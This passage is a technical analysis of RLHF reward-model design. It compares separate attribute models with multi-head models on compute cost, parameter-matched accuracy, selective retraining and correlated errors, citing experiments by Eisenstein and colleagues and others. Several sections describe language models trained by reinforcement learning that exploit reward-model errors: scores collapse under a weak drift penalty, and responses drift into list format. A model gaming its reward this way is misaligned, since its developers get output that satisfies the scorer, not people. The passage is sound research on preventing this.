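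When responses are very long, generating them takes most of a training run's time. According to *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when responses could have up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. However, such runs often use no reward model. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), computing the rewards took 11 seconds over 150 training steps, but that project used verifiable rewards, which a program can check.

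Separate measurements of scoring time are harder to find. Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026), in *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, note that two earlier studies of RLHF speed did not report it separately. One of those studies found that generation took over 85% of each step and training about 10%, which leaves at most 5% for the reward model, the reference model, the critic and everything else. If the three models split that 5% equally, adding another reward model would lengthen the step by less than 2%, and adding eighteen would lengthen it by about 30%. Sheng and colleagues' figures give a much looser limit, because generation and actor training took 58.9% of the time in their system and the other 41.1% includes training the critic.

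The hardware budget in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also suggests that a second reward model would need few extra GPUs. Its example design for training a 70-billion-parameter model uses 72 GPUs, of which 32 generate responses, 32 train the actor and 4 run a reward model of the same size. Another reward model of that size would raise the total to 76, an increase of about 6%.

How a developer organizes the scoring can affect speed more than the number of backbones. Pulipaka and colleagues tested small reward models on a laptop GPU with 6 GB of memory. In batches of eight, their engine scored 53.7 responses per second when it grouped responses of similar length and 10.0 when it padded short responses to match long ones. This fivefold difference is larger than the twofold difference from adding a second backbone. When they ran two copies of one reward model side by side, the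 copies together scored 1.2 responses per second, compared with 22.4 when a single copy handled both streams of requests. The two copies were probably slower because the GPU was short of memory. With another reward model, the second copy made little difference.

In best-of-$n$ sampling, scoring takes a larger share of the compute because there is no training. If an 8-billion-parameter language model writes 16 responses and two reward models of the same size score them, scoring takes twice as much compute as generation, since each response is generated once and scored twice. One shared backbone would halve the scoring compute for every prompt, including prompts from users waiting for a reply.

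### A fair comparison of accuracy

Two 8-billion-parameter reward models have 16 billion parameters in total, so if they are more accurate than one 8-billion-parameter multi-head model, the cause could be the separation or the extra parameters. Two 4-billion-parameter models would be a fairer comparison, because together they take up the same 16 GB as the multi-head model and need the same 1.6 × 10¹³ operations to score 1,000 tokens for both attributes.

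In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on how much model size matters. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, so every figure below is an average over 25 reward models. They trained the helpfulness models on HH-RLHF, the summary models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and the factuality models to judge whether one text supports another.

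| Backbone | Parameters | Helpfulness | Summaries | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 0.22 billion | 66.7 | 65.8 | 86.7 |
| T5-large | 0.77 billion | 68.5 | 69.3 | 88.3 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 69.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 |

Over the whole range of model sizes, each doubling raised accuracy by 0.7 points for helpfulness, 1.5 for summaries and 1.2 for factuality. A larger model isn't always more accurate, since Tanwar and Atanasova's GPT-2 Large did worse than GPT-2 Medium on helpfulness. But if two full-size models beat one shared model by one or two points, the extra parameters could easily be the reason.

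Some results hold up despite the mismatch in size. SMORM's joint model outperformed a baseline of two separate models that together had about twice as many parameters, so size can't explain its lead.

In another experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles, which average the scores of several reward models for the same attribute, for best-of-$n$ sampling. The table gives a rough comparison, at similar total size, between ensembles of five small models, each from a different pretraining run, and one model of the next size up. It shows how often a still larger reward model scored the selected response above an ordinary response.

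| Reward model | Total parameters | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five T5-base | 1.1 billion | 75.2 | 72.1 |
| One T5-large | 0.77 billion | 75.9 | 79.2 |
| Five T5-large | 3.85 billion | 79.2 | 85.0 |
| One T5-XL | 3 billion | 77.9 | 85.3 |

The single larger model won three of the four comparisons despite having fewer parameters. Splitting a fixed budget among several small backbones therefore hurts performance, and separate attribute models would have to gain enough from avoiding interference to make up for that. The ensembles don't show whether they would, because all five members scored the same attribute.

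A fair test shouldn't assume an even split of the parameter budget. Harmlessness might need less capacity than helpfulness, in which case 7 billion and 1 billion parameters could work better than 4 and 4. Base models of different sizes also differ in pretraining, even within one family. To avoid this problem, a researcher could keep the 8-billion-parameter backbone and compare two separate attribute models with two copies of a multi-head model trained with different random seeds. The copies' scores would be averaged for each attribute. Both designs would then have 16 billion parameters and the same base model.

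### Changing one attribute at a time

Suppose users find a new way to get dangerous answers, and the developer collects new harmlessness comparisons. With separate models, the developer can retrain only the harmlessness model and leave the helpfulness scores unchanged. Fine-tuning a shared backbone on the new comparisons would also change the helpfulness scores, so the developer would have to retest both attributes, or all nineteen in a model like ArmoRM.

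An outside audit of a separate harmlessness model remains valid as long as nobody changes that model's parameters. In a multi-head model, an update meant to improve helpfulness can invalidate an audit of harmlessness.

A multi-head model also lets the developer update some attributes independently. If the developer freezes the backbone and retrains only the harmlessness head, or an adapter that is active only for harmlessness, the other scores can't change. But the existing features may not be enough for a head to detect the new attack, and only a separate model lets the developer switch one attribute to a newer base model.

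A single-score model that mixes several attributes is the hardest to change selectively. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses single-score models with 1.7 billion parameters. About 2,400 of its training pairs isolate individual qualities by pairing a response with a rewrite that removes one valued feature and leaves the others intact.

Replacing one reward model still takes some care, because the new scores may be on a different scale. If they vary twice as much as the old ones, an unchanged weight in the combination rule gives the attribute twice the influence. The zero point can move too, since the Bradley–Terry loss leaves it arbitrary, separately for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the loss,

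$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2, \qquad \eta = 0.01$$

which pulls the average of the two scores toward zero. In the last two rounds of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues similarly penalized the square of each score. They also trained an extra reward model and an extra cost model on balanced data from all three rounds, so that they could judge every version of the language model by the same standard.

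Retraining a reward model usually takes a small share of the compute in an update. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* reports about 2,950 GPU-hours for its training runs, while sampling responses, scoring them and training the reward models took under 100. The new harmlessness scores affect the language model only if the developer trains it again, and that can change its helpfulness even if the helpfulness reward model stays the same.

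Separate models and multi-head models can both learn from data that carry only one kind of label. In a multi-head model, each head's loss covers only the pairs labeled for its attribute, as with SMORM's two heads.

When several heads share a backbone, training on a pair with only a helpfulness label changes that backbone, which can shift the harmlessness score of the same response with no harmlessness label to correct it. Sharing a backbone also requires the developer to have all the data in one place. If a hospital can't release its patients' conversations, it can train a separate model for medical accuracy on its own computers and provide only the scores. Adding medical accuracy to a shared backbone would require access to the conversations, and probably to the older data as well, since training on the new labels alone could make the existing heads less accurate.

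### Whether separate models make separate mistakes

Reinforcement learning seeks out responses that the reward models overrate. The most damaging ones are harmful answers that the helpfulness model scores too high and the harmlessness model fails to recognize as harmful. Suppose each model makes its mistake on a fraction $p$ of harmful answers, and the mistakes have correlation $\rho$. Both models are then wrong on a fraction

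$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two models are each wrong with probability $p = 0.1$, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if their mistakes are independent, 5.5% if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if the models always fail together. Separate backbones could lower the correlation, because a flaw in one network's features may not exist in the other's.

Research on ensembles of reward models provides indirect evidence. Gleave and Irving tried an ensemble in 2022 and got negative results. They suspected that its members were too similar because all came from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with their T5 models. Reward models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons regardless of random seed, but they often gave the highest score to different responses from the same set of 16 new ones. The table shows how often two helpfulness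 models gave the highest score to the same response, which would happen about 6% of the time by chance.

| Backbone | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 62.0 | 40.6 |
| T5-large | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| T5-XL | 54.7 | 43.6 |

Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more than models from different runs, partly because they made the same mistakes. When a T5-XL reward model picked the best of 32 responses, it scored its pick 1.71 higher than an ordinary response. The difference was 1.51 when other models from the same pretraining run did the scoring, and 1.38 when models from different runs did.

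This affected the results of training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models with a single T5-base helpfulness model and with ensembles of five, then scored their responses with a larger reward model. The table shows the average score at two values of $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Reward model | $\lambda = 0.05$ | $\lambda = 0.025$ |
|---|---|---|
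| One model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five models, same pretraining run | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five models, different pretraining runs | 1.75 | 1.22 |

With the weaker penalty, the language model could more freely exploit errors in the reward model. The score collapsed for the single model and for the ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, but fell much less for the ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. The advantage of separate pretraining was smaller in other settings. In best-of-32 sampling for helpfulness, the two kinds of ensemble built on T5-XL did not differ significantly when a language model was used as the judge.

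Even pretraining the reward models separately didn't remove mistakes that they all shared. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble of separately pretrained models, about half of the answers on the helpfulness task were in list form, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models, which had all learned from the same preference data, extrapolated in the same wrong way to responses unlike any in those data.

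Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared more efficient ensembles, with three members and a 7-billion-parameter Llama backbone. In best-of-$n$ sampling, three separate models and three low-rank adapters did best, ahead of three linear heads on a shared backbone. In PPO, the adapters did best. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the language model trained with adapters scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and the one trained with linear heads scored 4.20 ± 0.10, so the gap could be chance. The same table has a score of 4.16 for separate models, which is puzzling because the paper says PPO with separate models was impossible to run.

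Zhang, Chen and colleagues suspected that a shared backbone limits how much ensemble members can differ. This is likely when the heads learn from the same labels. On fixed features, the Bradley–Terry loss has no separate local minima, so training pushes all the heads toward the same predictions. However, in a later study that they cite, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found that linear heads on a shared backbone performed about as well as a full ensemble.

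These experiments varied random seeds, pretraining runs and adapters, but every member of an ensemble scored the same attribute. Models for different attributes also differ in their labels, as the table shows.

| Design | Pretraining | Fine-tuned backbone | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of linear heads | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Ensemble from one pretraining run | Shared | Separate | Shared |
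| Ensemble from different pretraining runs | Separate | Separate | Shared |
| Attribute heads on one backbone | Shared | Shared | Different |
| Separate attribute models, same base model | Shared | Separate | Different |
| Separate attribute models, different base models | Separate | Separate | Different |

Attribute heads are trained on different labels, which should make their mistakes less alike, so they may be more independent than the heads in an ensemble. But if the shared backbone gives a disguised request for bomb instructions the same features as an innocent chemistry question, all the heads fail together.

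Separate models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, such as Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, have a weaker form of the same problem. Each can learn to tell the two requests apart, but both start with the same blind spots, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that many of these remain after fine-tuning. Using different base models would reduce this overlap, but it would not help with a bias that both sets of annotators share, such as a preference for confident answers.

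Safe RLHF's data ranks every pair of responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a researcher could use it to measure directly whether sharing a backbone makes errors on the two attributes coincide more often. They could train two heads on one backbone and two separate models on these pairs, then count how often each design gets both rankings of the same pair wrong. The useful figure is the difference between the two counts, because some pairs are hard to judge on both attributes and even fully independent models would sometimes fail together.
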